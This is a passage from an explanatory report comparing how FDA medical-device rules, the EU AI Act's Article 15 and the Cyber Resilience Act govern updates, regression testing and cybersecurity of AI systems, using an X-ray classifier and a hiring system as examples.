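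If a second attempt reaches 91% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the manufacturer can release it after updating the device's labelling and telling users what has changed. Each new type of X-ray machine needs its own test, which must show that performance is statistically equivalent to that on the older machines. If a machine fails its test, the manufacturer leaves it off the list of supported machines.

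The gain of 24 detected tubes could consist of 38 new detections and 14 negative flips, which are tubes that the old model detected and the new one misses. The FDA does not ask for a count of negative flips, but it comes close in a sample question about whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and report differences that matter clinically.

In the FDA's example, the manufacturer also trains the model to recognise a collapsed lung. The model does this with the same sensitivity and specificity, but the change needs a new application because the plan did not include it.

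### Cybersecurity duties for medical devices

A change control plan includes little adversarial testing. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent tampering with the training and test data, and which cybersecurity checks will accompany an update. Most security requirements come from a separate provision, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and must supply patches, urgently for critical ones. They must also provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones. A sufficiently detailed list for an X-ray program that used OpenCV would have included the old copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV.

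The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats security as part of a device's safety and also covers surrounding systems, such as hospital networks and update servers. The 2023 edition recommended penetration testing, fuzzing, and other tests with malformed inputs. The 2026 edition still has a section on cybersecurity testing, and it distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity from those that are unlikely to.

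Suppose the X-ray company releases its retrained model with a new image decoder. If the 2,000 test images are all valid files, the model could pass every test in the plan even though the decoder has a buffer overflow, so the company also has to fuzz the decoder. Patching only the decoder usually doesn't require a new application, because the FDA generally exempts changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity.

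### Criticism of the FDA's plans

People who commented on the FDA's draft asked for clearer rules and more types of permitted change. The FDA added some types and explained which applications can include a plan, but Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the final guidance still allowed much the same changes as the draft. The FDA is cautious because it would find most changes to a device's approved uses difficult to judge in advance.

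The plans also suit manufacturers that control their own models. A device built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper creates no new duties, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

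### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires such a system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

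Robustness here includes coping with errors and faults, for example through backup systems. Article 15 also lists cybersecurity threats that the provider must address where appropriate: manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not prescribe a particular test or score. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

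Before sale, a high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan in the first assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

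A provider could document how a hiring system will learn from new applications and the limits within which its performance may vary. Changes within those limits would not require a new assessment, but using the system to decide whom to dismiss would. The FDA's approach is similar, but the FDA reviews the plan. Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring.

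These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products (Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

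The main weakness of Article 15 is its vagueness. Without technical standards, a provider cannot easily tell what level of robustness is "appropriate" or how to demonstrate it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that EU lawmakers acknowledged the problem and justified the delay by saying that standards and other support had to be in place first. The delay gives providers time to prepare, but it also leaves people assessed by hiring systems without Article 15's protection for another 16 months.

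Under another part of the Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had to conduct and document adversarial testing since August 2025. The Omnibus did not change the date on which the EU's AI Office begins full enforcement, 2 August 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, with or without AI. If a product depends on a server that its manufacturer designed, such as an inference server behind a phone app, the Act covers the server too. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website, or medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

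Manufacturers must carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. They must list its components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must separate security updates from new features. This separation makes regression testing easier, because a customer can install an urgent fix without also receiving a new model or a different message format.

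These duties begin in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

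This duty does not cover bugs that nobody has exploited or vulnerabilities that the manufacturer patched before anyone exploited them (TechTarget, 2026). The duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers do not have to search all their old products for exploited flaws. A customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026).

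Many inference servers are open-source projects. An organisation that supports such a project without selling it as a product is called an open-source steward. Stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in development, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the online platform for these reports.

cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026) criticized the platform because manufacturers still could not use it on 29 June, less than three months before the first deadline. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that the platform would be ready by 11 September, after a testing period. The platform is attractive to attackers because it collects information about flaws that some manufacturers have not yet fixed. ENISA is legally responsible for protecting that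 information.

### Duties that apply in December 2026

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow an FDA change control plan | Applies to manufacturers with an authorised plan |
| Meet the FDA's cybersecurity requirements for cyber devices | Applies |
| Meet Article 15 in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Meet Article 15 in AI safety components of regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
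| Test the most powerful general-purpose models with attacks (AI Act) | Applies |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Test products regularly and supply security updates (Cyber Resilience Act) | Starts on 11 December 2027, as originally planned |

### How the rules compare

| | FDA rules | AI Act, high-risk systems | Cyber Resilience Act |
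|---|---|---|---|
| Do they name adversarial tests? | Not in the change control guidance; the cybersecurity guidance has recommended fuzzing and penetration tests | They name attacks, including adversarial examples, but no specific tests | They require regular security tests but name no method |
| Do they require comparison with the previous version? | Yes, under a change control plan, and with the original too | No | No |
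| Do they cover the surrounding software? | Yes, the whole device | Yes, the whole AI system | Yes, the whole product, including components from other suppliers |

The AI Act does not require a comparison with the previous version, which could matter when an update lowers a system's accuracy. For example, if a provider's instructions state that a system is at least 90% accurate, and an update lowers its accuracy from 95% to 91%, the system still meets its stated level. A regulator might argue that it no longer performs "consistently", but the Act does not specify how large a drop is allowed. Under an FDA plan, the comparison with the previous version would reveal the loss, and the pass marks would determine whether the manufacturer could release the update.

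The FDA's rules are weaker on attacks against the model itself. An update could make an X-ray classifier more accurate but also easier to fool with a slightly altered image, as happened to image classifiers trained only to avoid ordinary negative flips. Neither comparing the versions on unaltered images nor fuzz testing the decoder would reveal this. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples as a threat, so a provider would struggle to justify an update without testing against them.

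If a product classified as a high-risk AI system meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and its declaration of conformity demonstrates this, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust.
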